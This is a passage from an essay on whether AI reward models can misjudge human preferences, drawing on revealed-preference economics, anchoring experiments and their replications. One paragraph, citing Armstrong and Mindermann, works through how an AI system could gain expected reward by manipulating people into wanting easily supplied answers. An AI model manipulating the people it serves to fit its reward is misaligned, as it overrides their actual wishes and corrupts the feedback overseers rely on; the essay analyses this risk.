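This view now depends on which interpretations count. Lewis would leave this to common sense, which varies between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect how people assess their own values. Judgements about which interpretation is reasonable may therefore be as unstable as Steiner's meta-preferences.

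In her introduction to *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), Marcia Cavell sets out Davidson's answer to the related worry that interpretations of a person's desires are merely subjective because interpreters can't avoid using their own values. Davidson's answer is that this would follow only if we had some other idea of what the person's desires are really like. Since we don't, the best available interpretation is as objective as anything could be. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a fact beyond all interpretation, but it is less useful when two competent interpreters disagree, or when the interpreter is a developer whose own preference for long answers may affect the interpretation.

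The definition at least makes it easy to see how such disagreements affect what counts as a miss. Admitting more interpretations can only reduce the number of misses. No plausible standard admits an interpretation on which people want gibberish, so rewarding gibberish is still a miss. The case of A and B depends on which interpretations are admitted. A critic who rules out any interpretation on which polish matters more than correctness can turn the second model's ranking into a miss, but must then defend that rule as a judgement about what people have reason to want.

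Fitting the annotators' answers isn't enough to make the reward model itself an acceptable interpretation. A developer could treat it as one, with the Bradley-Terry formula as a planner that is rational apart from random noise and the scores as a reward function, and together they may fit the answers well. But if that were enough, the model would always agree with at least one acceptable interpretation, itself, and could never miss. It would also be a poor interpretation by the standards of Lewis or Dennett. It covers only a small part of a person's conduct and assigns her no beliefs, so it can't distinguish an annotator who likes long answers from one who thinks they are more likely to be correct. If an interpretation that makes sense of the rest of her life happens to rank answers as the model does, that agreement, rather than the model's own scores, would vindicate the model.

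An AI system could still make its reward model look like a good interpretation by changing people until they fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system can have an incentive to do this. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that whatever people pursue after being manipulated is what they truly want. If it leaves them alone, it expects a reward of 10. If it manipulates them into wanting something easy to supply, such as long answers, it gets 100 if the hypothesis is right and 9.5 if it isn't. That averages about 10.4, so it manipulates them. Two interpretations then fit everything they do. One is that they now want long answers and rationally ask for them. Another is that they still want what they always wanted and the system has overridden it.

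## Judging outcomes from inconsistent choices without assuming true preferences

Interpreting people charitably requires a judgement about what they could sensibly want. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid both that judgement and the assumption of a hidden ranking. They distinguish two reasons for using people's choices to decide what is good for them. The choices may reveal what people are really after, or it may be enough that people made them, whatever lies behind them. Bernheim and Rangel adopt the second reason. They follow a person's choices where these agree, and accept that there may be no answer where the choices conflict.

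### Never choosing one thing when another is available

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the menu of options the person can choose from. The ancillary condition, d, is any feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that someone choosing on her behalf shouldn't treat as making an option better or worse. Examples include which option is the default and a number she happened to see beforehand.

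They separate features of the options from features of the condition by imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a planner has to give her a red car or a green one, colour means the same as it would if she were choosing, so it belongs to the option. The rating scale she would have used no longer matters once the planner decides, so it belongs to d. This rule also stops a theorist from making any behaviour look consistent by writing every detail of the situation into the options.

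Let C(X, d) be the options she is willing to choose in a given situation. She unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if

y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

In other words, she never chooses y when x is available. She needn't always choose x, because the menu may contain something she likes better. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something, and that the situations they consider include every finite menu under at least one condition. So when the menu contains only x and y, she must choose x.

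Some pairs of options remain unranked. In one example, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. His choices don't settle which outcome is better for him. One could argue for taking nothing, since he chose that from the full range, or for the jam, since he chose it when the decision was less overwhelming.

### Why the ranking cannot run in a circle

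Suppose that a person unambiguously chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

1. Put all three on one menu.
2. She doesn't choose y, because x is available.
3. She doesn't choose z, because y is available.
4. She doesn't choose x, because z is available.
5. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something.

The same steps rule out a circle of any length, so nobody can use this ranking to run a money pump.

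The proof needs the menu with all three options. Suppose she picks x over y, y over z and z over x when she sees them in pairs, and picks x when she sees all three. She has then chosen both x and z when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other and there is no cycle. If only the choices from pairs counted, the cycle would remain and every option would rank below another. Developers of reward models mostly collect comparisons between two answers, so to be sure of avoiding cycles, they would also need to know what annotators choose from larger menus.

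The ranking also never contradicts a choice. If she chooses y from some menu, nothing else on that menu ranks above y. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property ranks more pairs. If another ranking put x above y where P* doesn't, there must be a menu containing x from which she chose y, and the other ranking would contradict that choice.

### Two answers above gibberish

If people would also reject C, the gibberish, when offered all three answers, then each person unambiguously chooses A over C and B over C.

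A rating isn't strictly a choice, but a developer could count it as choosing the higher-rated answer. Someone who picks A in a side-by-side comparison but rates B higher then doesn't unambiguously choose either one. Leaving out the ratings wouldn't remove the ambiguity for an annotator who picks A 60% of the time and B the other 40%.

Other annotators may favour A in every format, or B in every format, so the two answers are ranked for each of them. Bernheim and Rangel's version for groups counts a change as an improvement only if every member unambiguously chooses it. The group therefore has no ranking between A and B, but both still rank above C.

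The word "never" makes this standard very strict. If an annotator accidentally clicked on C once in a thousand comparisons with A, those two would be unranked as well. Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons against going by what people usually choose and disregarding the exceptions. Researchers can invent as many variants of a condition as they like, so there is no neutral way to count how often someone chooses each option. An unusual condition may also be the one in which people choose best, for example if they misunderstand the information unless it is presented in one particular way.

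### Leaving out situations that people misread

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude situations in which people misread their options. Excluding a situation can add pairs to the ranking but can't remove any, because it leaves fewer choices that could conflict. In one example, a man chooses x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, his choice of x is the better guide. In another, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect. An accidental click on gibberish would probably count as a mistake under this definition.

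A developer could apply this to A and B by testing whether annotators understood what they read. If some annotators gave B a high rating while wrongly believing that it contained facts missing from A, the developer could exclude those ratings. Anyone who always chose A in comparisons would then unambiguously choose it over B. But if the annotators understood both answers and cared more about polish when rating, the developer could not justify the exclusion as correcting for a misreading.

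In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira discusses a different filter, which counts only the choices people make after rational deliberation. This could settle more conflicts, but it requires evidence about how people reached each choice, and someone has to decide what counts as rational.

For Bernheim and Rangel, asking people which of their conflicting answers should count, much as Steiner proposes with meta-preferences, only creates another choice situation. Adding it to the others can't rank any new pairs and may unrank some. It would resolve the conflict only if it took precedence over the original choices, and justifying that by choice would require asking a further question about which choices should take precedence, and so on without end.

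### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar theory, in which a person chooses from a set of options A under a frame f. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue.

Their ranking uses only menus of two options. It puts x above y if the person chooses x over y in every frame. This ranks more pairs than Bernheim and Rangel's relation does. If the shopper always takes strawberry jam when the only alternative is nothing, jam ranks above taking nothing, whatever he does when he faces thirty flavours. But the ranking can contain cycles unless his choices satisfy further conditions, because it ignores the larger menus that the proof relies on.

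Salant and Rubinstein also show that a ranking built from choices can mix up what people like with what they notice. Suppose someone considers only the first few options she notices and picks the one she likes best, and the number she considers varies from one occasion to the next. Then x ranks above y only if she likes it better and notices it sooner. If an annotator likes answer A better but notices B first because it is more polished, she will choose B when she considers one answer and A when she considers both. The two answers are then unranked, although she clearly prefers A.

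### People whose choices do not move

Often each person answers in only one format, so nobody can see whether her answers would differ between formats. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what can still be inferred from such data. They use records from a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join its pension plan, and 49.1% did. The firm then began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out, and 85.9% stayed in.

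Suppose the employees hired before and after the change were alike, and automatic enrolment never put off anyone who would have signed up. Then the 49.1% who signed up would have been in the plan under either rule, and the 14.1% who opted out would have stayed out under either rule, so 63.2% of employees choose consistently. If people prefer what they choose under both rules, 77.7% of these consistent employees (49.1/63.2) prefer to be in the plan.

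The remaining 36.8% went along with whatever the default was. The share of all employees who prefer to be in the plan is therefore between 49.1%, if none of this group do, and 85.9%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, researchers have to make an assumption about how these employees compare with the consistent ones. Goldin and Reck found that groups with more consistent employees also contained more who preferred to join, so it would be risky to assume the two kinds are alike. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, they estimate that about 71% of the inconsistent employees and 75% of all employees prefer to be in the plan.

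The same arithmetic applies to A and B. Suppose a developer randomly assigns annotators either to compare the two answers or to rate each one separately. Of those who compare them, 60% choose A, but only 30% of those who rate them give A the higher rating, and there are no ties. If no one who would choose B in a comparison would rate A higher, the population divides as follows.

| Side by side | Higher rating | Share of people |
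|---|---|---|
| A | A | 30% |
| B | B | 40% |
| A | B | 30% |

Of the 70% who are consistent, only 30/70, or about 43%, favour A. Most annotators choose A when they see both answers, but most of those whose choice doesn't depend on the format favour B. If the people who switch have a preference, the share of all annotators who prefer A could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Goldin and Reck point out that anyone who thinks the people who switch have no preference can consider only the consistent group.

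The method can't detect a bias that affects both comparisons and ratings. Annotators who mistake polish for accuracy in both formats count as consistent, and their error looks like a preference for B.

### Ranking too little, or ranking the wrong way

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the unambiguous ranking typically covers few pairs, and fewer as researchers collect more data. Each new format gives people another chance to choose differently. A developer who tried hundreds of formats might be able to rank almost nothing, except to place gibberish below everything else.

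Bernheim and Rangel accept the ambiguity as a fact about people's choices. They also prove that if someone's choices are always close to those that maximise an ordinary utility function, the unambiguous ranking is close to that function's ranking. The unambiguous ranking leaves many options unranked only when choices conflict a lot. This is a good reply to the objection that the standard is useless, but it won't help a developer who has to choose between A and B.

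Rubinstein and Salant would instead assume that people have underlying preferences, propose a specific account of how errors distort them, and infer the preferences from the answers. This can rank pairs that the unambiguous relation leaves open, and can even reverse a ranking on which all the answers agree. In their example, a person ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another, putting b above a both times. Suppose that whenever she gets two options the wrong way round, she also reverses the order of everything between them. If her true order were c, b, a, d, her second answer would have wrongly moved a above c. Since b lies between those two, a should have moved above b as well, but it didn't. The only possible true orders that pass this check are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, which both put a above b.

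This invented example shows that people can give the same answer under every condition and still be wrong. But to use it to defend the gibberish, someone would need a believable account of an error that makes everyone reject, in every format, something they actually want.

### Whether choices should define what is good for people

A more basic objection is that choices may have nothing to do with well-being. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in a pile and chooses the top one. An observer might conclude that he thinks this candidate is better, but he ignored the contents and just likes the top position. They also imagine a person whose happiness can be measured perfectly and who consistently chooses whatever makes her least happy. Her choices are coherent, but it would be absurd to treat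 them as a guide to her well-being.

If the order of the files were switched, the man would choose the other candidate, which would reveal the first problem. Switching the order of the answers would likewise reveal annotators who always pick the one on the left. No change of conditions would reveal the problem with the second person, who behaves like Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner. If choices are a good guide merely because people made them, it is hard to see why hers should be an exception.

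In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer fully agrees with everything in his earlier work. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, restate the case for relying on choices as three premises: people are the best judges of their own well-being, each person's judgements come from one stable set of preferences, and people choose what they judge to be best. Evidence that people construct preferences threatens the idea of one stable set, or at least its link to choices. But people could still be the best judges of their own well-being even if their judgements changed from day to day.

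If choices matter because they express people's judgements, there is a reason to disregard the choice of the man who picks the top file, since he hasn't judged the candidates. The same goes for the woman who minimises her own happiness, if her choices come from a fault rather than her judgement. But researchers then need evidence besides the choices themselves to tell which ones express a judgement.

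Bernheim and Taubinsky let each person decide what well-being consists of. They imagine Norman, who pays an extra $100 in tax that helps flood victims. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears about the flood and assumes the government wasted his $100. In their account, whether he is better off depends on how much he cares about what really happens and how much he cares about his own state of mind. The same question applies to a user who never discovers the error in a polished answer.

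### Which mistakes to exclude

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts that ranking options only where choices agree does not require assuming a hidden rational agent. He objects to excluding some of the choices before ranking, which he thinks resembles preference purification.

He does not dispute easy cases. For example, Norma has been told that a yellow box contains pears and a red box contains apples, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. If she would have taken the red box after looking inside both, it is reasonable to conclude that the red box is better for her.

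A harder case is an experiment by Bernheim and colleagues. People said how much an investment was worth to them after learning either its final payout or its rate of return. The two descriptions were equivalent, but anyone who didn't understand compound interest might value them differently. The researchers treated such a person's valuation of the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the payout and the rate of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. He also doubts that people untrained in finance first work out the facts and then apply their tastes to them, so he sees no clear way to separate a factual error from an unusual taste.

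The exclusion seems reasonable in this case, because people who know only the rate have to calculate the payout, and some can't. Sugden's objection is stronger when applied to A and B. An annotator who rates B alone has read all of B and lacks only the comparison with A. Neither facts nor logic can settle whether that comparison corrects her view of B or just changes it.

### Valuing opportunity instead

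In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes an opportunity criterion instead of ranking outcomes by people's preferences. It starts from the idea that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not her choices are consistent. He addresses citizens deciding what arrangements to agree to, not a planner deciding what is good for them.

Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can know that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether at 70 you will want to go on a world cruise, pay for care or leave money to stray dogs, even if you change your mind every week. Sugden (2004) also models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose preferences are incoherent. The result satisfies his criterion, which suggests that competition makes money pumps harmless overall.

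The commentary *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it doesn't draw enough on psychology. The shopper who leaves with nothing when he sees thirty jams is a difficult case for the proposal, because the extra flavours seem to have done him no good. Sugden could answer that the shopper could still have taken the strawberry jam.

The criterion is easiest to apply when one menu contains everything on another and more. A chatbot that will write either A or B on request offers more than one that writes only B, even if people can't decide which answer they prefer. A reward model that scores the chatbot that writes only B higher has missed what Sugden values. But the criterion can't rank a chatbot that writes only A against one that writes only B, because neither menu contains the other. For the same reason, it can't rank a chatbot that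 writes only A above one that writes only gibberish, unless we add that nobody ever chooses the gibberish.

### Condemning a proxy with a partial ranking

By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, a reward model misses when it ranks y above x although people unambiguously choose x over y. Suppose people unambiguously choose both A and B over C, but neither A nor B over the other. Leaving aside ties, the standard rules out four of the six possible orders and allows A, B, C and B, A, C.

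The model that ranks gibberish first is among the four. It has missed even if nobody had a preference before reading the answers and no fact settles whether A is better than B. The sceptical argument is right that a miss needs a target, but the target needn't rank every pair, because a single ranked pair is enough to show that a model has the order wrong.

The other model ranks B first, and its order is one of the two that remain. A system optimised against it writes B, and there is no other answer on the menu that everybody unambiguously chooses over B. This is true however the developer trained the model, so critics who claim that the system wrote a worse answer must first justify excluding the ratings.

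## What stays the same when the answers move

By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, a reward model can be called wrong only about pairs that people rank the same way under every condition. We need experiments to find out how much of a ranking is that stable. In the best-known ones, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used irrelevant numbers to raise and lower people's valuations, then looked at what stayed the same.

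### Prices that follow a social security number

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number, an American identity number, into a price. Someone whose number ended in 25 first said whether they would buy each product for $25, then named the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The two digits served as an anchor, an irrelevant number that people see before valuing something and that shifts their valuation.

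Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. These are the average offers for four of the products, with the students sorted into five groups by their numbers:

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Next fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
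| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Next fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The offers roughly triple from the top of each column to the bottom. But in every row the offers are higher for the keyboard than for the trackball, and higher for the rare wine than for the average one, and over 95% of the students priced them in that order. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. An accident sets the overall level of a person's valuations, but the valuations are orderly relative to one another.

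The order holds only within a person, or among people with similar anchors. Students with anchors in the highest fifth offered more for the trackball than students in the lowest fifth offered for the keyboard. The two pairs were also easy to rank. One wine had a better rating than the other, and students who knew that keyboards usually cost more than trackballs might have offered more for the keyboard even if they preferred the trackball. The order was less consistent between different kinds of products. The lowest fifth offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the average wine, while the highest fifth offered $7 more for the wine, but each group had only eleven students, so this reversal could be due to chance.

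### Pricing an unpleasant noise

Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise for most of their other experiments because it has no familiar market price. In one, 132 people, nearly all of them students, listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The experimenters asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and did not ask the rest either question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and went through the three durations three times.

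People asked for 60 cents on average after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 44 cents after no question. The difference didn't shrink over the nine rounds, even though they knew exactly what they were pricing. They also asked for more for longer noises, with averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three durations. The ratios between these prices did not differ significantly between the groups, so the anchor seems to have multiplied all of a person's prices by about the same factor.

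The ratios varied more in later experiments. Ninety students priced noises ten times as long, with the first three digits of their social security numbers as the anchor. Those who began with the shortest noise asked $3.78 for it and $7.15 for the longest, a ratio of 1.9. Those who began with the longest asked $5.16 for it and $2.01 for the shortest, a ratio of 2.6. When other students bid against each other in an auction, the longest noise cost 2.8 times as much as the shortest after a low anchor and 4.5 times as much after a high one. Average prices rose with duration every time, but the ratio between the longest and shortest noises depended on the procedure.

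The ninety students also ranked eleven events by how annoying they were. Five minutes of the noise came second on average, behind missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of finding that a carton of milk had gone off. Students with high numbers had asked for 62% more money than students with low numbers, but they didn't rank the noise as any more annoying. A sample of ninety is enough to rule out a strong effect of the anchor on the ranking, but not a weak one. It looks as if the students knew how bad the noise was but had no settled idea of how much money that was worth.

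### How one answer constrains the next

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call imprinting. They think people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact price. Suppose a woman would consider anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would buy the average wine for $25, her range doesn't determine her answer, and almost anything might lead her to say yes. Once she has said yes, she treats that answer as a precedent. She has valued the average wine at $25 or more, so she concludes that the rare one must be worth more than that.

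They tested this on 44 students, who priced three different noises. Before each price, the students answered a question about a sum of money, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half of them and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the rest. If people used the sums as information, the latest should have mattered at least as much as the earliest. Students who began with 10 cents gave a first price of 34 cents on average, and those who began with 90 gave 73. Before pricing the third noise, the students who began with 10 cents had just answered a question about 90 cents, and the others had answered one about 10. Those who began with 10 cents still asked for less, 45 cents compared with 63.

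If imprinting is right, consistent answers are poor evidence that someone had values before the first question. A person who remembers all her choices and keeps the later ones in line with them will never violate transitivity, even if she picked the first at random. But imprinting can't explain the order of the woman's prices. An accident may have set the prices themselves, but she can get from "the average wine is worth $25" to "the rare wine is worth more" only if she already ranks the rare wine higher.

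The order of people's preferences can move too, as the last experiment shows. Fifty-nine people at Berkeley chose between enduring the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. The opening question asked half of them to compare a medium drink with one minute of noise, and the other half to compare it with three minutes. On average, the people asked about one minute then preferred the noise to the drink only if it lasted less than 82 seconds, while the others would put up with 162 seconds. A typical person in the one-minute group would therefore choose the drink over two minutes of noise, while a typical person in the three-minute group would choose the noise.

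People reliably rank more of something bad below less of it, and a clearly better wine above a worse one, but the rate at which they trade one thing for a different thing changes, whether they are trading dollars for noise or noise for vinegar. This difference matters more than the one between orders and levels, because a price is itself a ranking of a thing against money. The experiments with gambles also found trouble with trade-offs between different things. The effect of a question about cents may be narrow, since it didn't change how the noise ranked against spoiled milk, or detectably change how many people chose the noise over having a finger squeezed in a vice.

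### Whether other researchers find the same thing

Journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely co-authored, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The more recent retraction, in September 2026, followed *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, in which Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) identified duplicated and implausible data. Nobody seems to have published a similar examination of the 2003 data, so any conclusion should rest on experiments by other people.

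Those experiments produced conflicting results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) had students price goods such as a keyboard and a calculator after a computer gave each student a random number as an anchor. A correlation of 0 means prices are unrelated to the anchor, and 1 means they follow it exactly. The correlations reported in 2003 were between 0.32 and 0.52. Fudenberg and colleagues found correlations between -0.11 and 0.21 for selling prices and almost no correlation for buying prices. They found no effect on lottery prices.

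The economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with 10-cent and 50-cent questions. The higher anchor raised prices by 29%, about half the original effect, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so they called the result a failure to replicate. In a 2013 post on their blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson replied that the result was too imprecise to count as a failure, because it was compatible both with no effect and with an effect larger than the original. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left a low anchor little room to pull them down. The imprecision is a good reason not to call the result a failure, but it also means that the result doesn't support the original. Simonsohn and his colleagues also argued that the significance levels in the 2003 paper don't look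 like the product of selective reporting. Their test assumes that the data are genuine, so it can't resolve doubts about where the data came from.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, did find anchoring. In their first two experiments, with 198 students in total, the correlations between anchors and offers ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. In both experiments, average offers were higher for a keyboard than for a mouse, and higher for a fancy dinner than for an ordinary one, in every quintile of the anchors. In the first experiment, the keyboard and the fancy dinner had almost identical average offers, and which was higher varied from quintile to quintile. These results independently support the idea that the order stays steady when one option is clearly better, at least in averages.

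In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) suspect that anchors work only when people take them as a hint about what a thing is worth. To rule out such hints, they had 316 people roll a die to generate their own anchor before pricing a bottle of wine. People with high anchors asked for €6.07 on average and people with low ones €5.79, a difference that could be due to chance. They then reviewed 19 experiments with real stakes and found that anchors mattered only where participants could have thought the number was informative. They counted social security numbers as such a case because about a third of the participants in one earlier study had thought their number was informative.

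If Ioannidis and colleagues are right, anchoring shows that people are gullible about prices, but is little evidence of whether they have preferences. The support for this view is still thin. The only experiments they count as plainly random are their own and those by Fudenberg and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues had many of their students draw numbers from a pack of cards, and found no sign that this weakened the effect. Ioannidis and colleagues don't count these experiments as plainly random because the instructions never ruled out a link between the cards and the real price. That may be correct, but such a judgement is easier to make once the results are known.

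*Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), gives the best estimate of the effect's size. The average correlation between anchor and price was about 0.27. It was about 0.21 when the anchors were random, and about 0.13 in the studies with available raw data. Squaring these correlations shows that the anchor accounts for roughly 7%, 4% and 2% of the variation in prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reviews a much larger literature, covering judgements of all kinds. The average effect there is large, but random numbers have little or no effect, and effects are smaller when people have money at stake.

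Irrelevant numbers therefore probably do move valuations, but tripling the price of a keyboard isn't typical. Even when anchoring effects are small, price levels aren't trustworthy, because the format also moves them, as it did with the coffee mugs. People seem to have a rough range of valuations. In sixteen field studies of customers who could pay whatever they wanted, *Anchoring in Payment* found that the difference between two anchors' effects depended much more on how far apart the anchors stood among the sums people actually pay than on the number of dollars between them. Two absurdly high suggestions may be $50 apart and still have nearly the same effect.

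### When being arbitrary is reasonable

A person with only a rough range has an incomplete preference, meaning a ranking with gaps. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) argues that such a person can be both coherently arbitrary and perfectly rational. It distinguishes what she prefers from her policy for acting when her preferences don't determine a choice.

An experiment in the supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* gives some evidence of such ranges. Some students stated the smallest sum they would take instead of a university mug, and their answers averaged $9.50. Others stated the largest sum at which they would still take the mug, and their answers averaged $7.36. If everyone had an exact value for the mug, the two averages should have been about the same. People seem reluctant to commit themselves either way on sums between the two, much as they will call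 a man of a certain height neither tall nor not tall.

Arbitrary choices can leave a person worse off when they are inconsistent with each other. Suppose a woman has no ranking between a bottle of wine and a book. She swaps the wine for the book, and later swaps the book for a slightly smaller bottle of the same wine. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she now has less wine than she started with. If she had used the first swap as a precedent for ranking the book above the full bottle, she would also have had to rank it above the smaller bottle, and would have refused the second swap. Sticking to that precedent would have protected her even if her social security number had decided it.

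The supplement tests this with simulated traders. Each holds two goods, ranks one good above another only when it is better on both of two features, and receives 50 offers. Over a million runs, traders who followed their own precedents often ended up definitely better off, and never definitely worse off, than traders who chose at random whenever their preferences didn't rank the options. But this advantage shrank when traders had a 10% chance of forgetting each precedent in every round, and traders who refused any swap their preferences didn't require then often did better. An annotator who judges hundreds of answers over several weeks may also forget earlier judgments.

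This defends people's rationality but implies, as the sceptic claims, that they had no preference in the cases that set the precedents. It therefore makes the third premise of the sceptical argument easier to accept, because someone can lack a ranking of two options without being confused or careless.

In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) offer another defense of people. They agree that people often construct preferences, but argue that this doesn't have to make them incoherent, because the way a question is asked can convey information. In one of their examples, two applicants seek a job that uses an unfamiliar programming language. One has better grades and has written 10 programs in the language, and the other has worse grades and has written 70. People who saw only one applicant offered a higher salary to the one with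 better grades, while people who saw both offered more to the one with more experience. Someone who has never heard of the language can't tell whether 10 programs is a lot until she sees that another applicant has written 70, and her preference changes because she has learned this.

An anchor could work in the same way if people take it as a hint about value, as Ioannidis and colleagues suspect. This explanation is less plausible for people who have just heard the noise they are pricing than for an annotator who rates B highly until she sees A beside it.

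### What comparisons and ratings pass on

An example in the instructions, or the first answer an annotator rates, may raise all her ratings by the same amount. This bias cancels out when she compares A with B, so it doesn't affect a reward model trained on comparisons. A model trained to predict her ratings can learn the bias as part of an answer's quality.

In the example, A averages 4.9, B averages 5.4 and C, the gibberish, averages 1.1. Suppose one annotator rates everything a point higher than average and another a point lower. Both put B half a point above A. But if the generous annotator rates only A and the strict one rates only B, A gets 5.9 and B gets 4.4. The model learns that A is better by 1.5 points, even though both annotators prefer B. C's low ranking is less likely to change, because even if the generous annotator rated C and the strict one rated A, A would still score higher,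 3.9 to 2.1.

Using more annotators reduces the problem. If their rating levels vary with a standard deviation of one point and n randomly assigned people rate each answer, the gap between two answers has a typical error of √(2/n), which is about 0.8 points for three people and 0.14 for a hundred. The developer can also subtract each annotator's average rating, if they all rate similar answers. Another option is to pair ratings only when they come from the same person, since pairing one person's rating of A with another's rating of B leaves the error in.

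Ratings can also be insensitive to quantity. Ariely and colleagues cite a survey in which people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as others would pay to clean up all of them. In another study, people priced small and large amounts of ordinary goods such as toilet paper and tuna, and the price difference was 2.5 times as big when the same person priced both amounts. Likewise, an answer with five mistakes may get about the same rating as an answer with one when different annotators rate them. An annotator who sees both together is more likely to notice the difference and rate the worse answer lower.

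Comparisons also lose information. Developers usually keep only which answer won, so the model estimates the size of the gap from how many annotators agree. If 99% of them prefer an answer because it fixes a typo, the formula scores it 4.6 higher than the alternative. If 60% prefer an answer because it fixes a serious mistake that the other annotators overlooked, the formula scores it only 0.4 higher.

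Comparing A with B doesn't protect an annotator from arbitrary influences either, because she still has to make a trade-off, like the one between noise and vinegar. If the first example in her instructions shows a short, correct answer winning, she may take it as a precedent and favour short answers from then on. A colleague whose instructions open with a polished answer winning could favour polished answers just as consistently. A developer who trained a reward model on either annotator's choices and tested it on more choices by the same person would find nothing wrong with it.

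## Whether experience and stakes uncover preferences or create them

Two annotators whose instructions open with opposite examples can each be consistent and still disagree about A and B. Practice might lead them to agree if both have a preference they haven't worked out yet, but if neither does, it might only make each more confident in the habit she started with. Many people in the experiments on constructed preferences were new to the task and had little at stake, so some economists suspected that experience and larger rewards would reveal a stable ranking.

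### Two accounts of what practice does

Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to eliminate preference reversals, developed this suspicion into the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He holds that people have the preferences standard theory describes but must discover what they are. Beginners make mistakes because they lack experience and often motivation. They learn how their surroundings work and what they want through repeated choices, rewards and feedback. Only choices made late in this process reveal their preferences, so reversals among beginners are not evidence that the preferences are missing.

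In some experiments, the researcher fixes what an item is worth to each participant, for instance by promising to buy it back for a set sum. With practice, people's bids can converge on that value. *Preference Discovery*, which formalizes Plott's hypothesis, treats this as suggestive evidence for it. But the dispute is about whether people have such a value when nobody has set it for them.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, set out a rival account, the shaping hypothesis. It says that people adjust their preferences in response to the prices they see. A simple version is

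new asking price = old asking price + θ × (market price - old asking price)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.5, a woman who asks £5 for a lottery ticket and sees a market price of £3 will ask £4 next time.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart by watching one person. Suppose the ticket is really worth £3 to her, she asks £5, and the market price is £4. She has missed a sale that would have left her £1 better off, so if she learns from her mistakes she will ask less next time. Shaping also predicts that she will ask less, because the price is below £5. Economists call the pressure to correct costly mistakes market discipline. She would have faced no such pressure if the price had been £6, because she would have sold for £6 anyway and lost nothing by asking £5.

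If people discover preferences they already have, similar groups that start with different valuations should converge on the same ones, but if the setting shapes their preferences, groups that see different prices can settle on different valuations and keep them.

### Markets that removed the reversals

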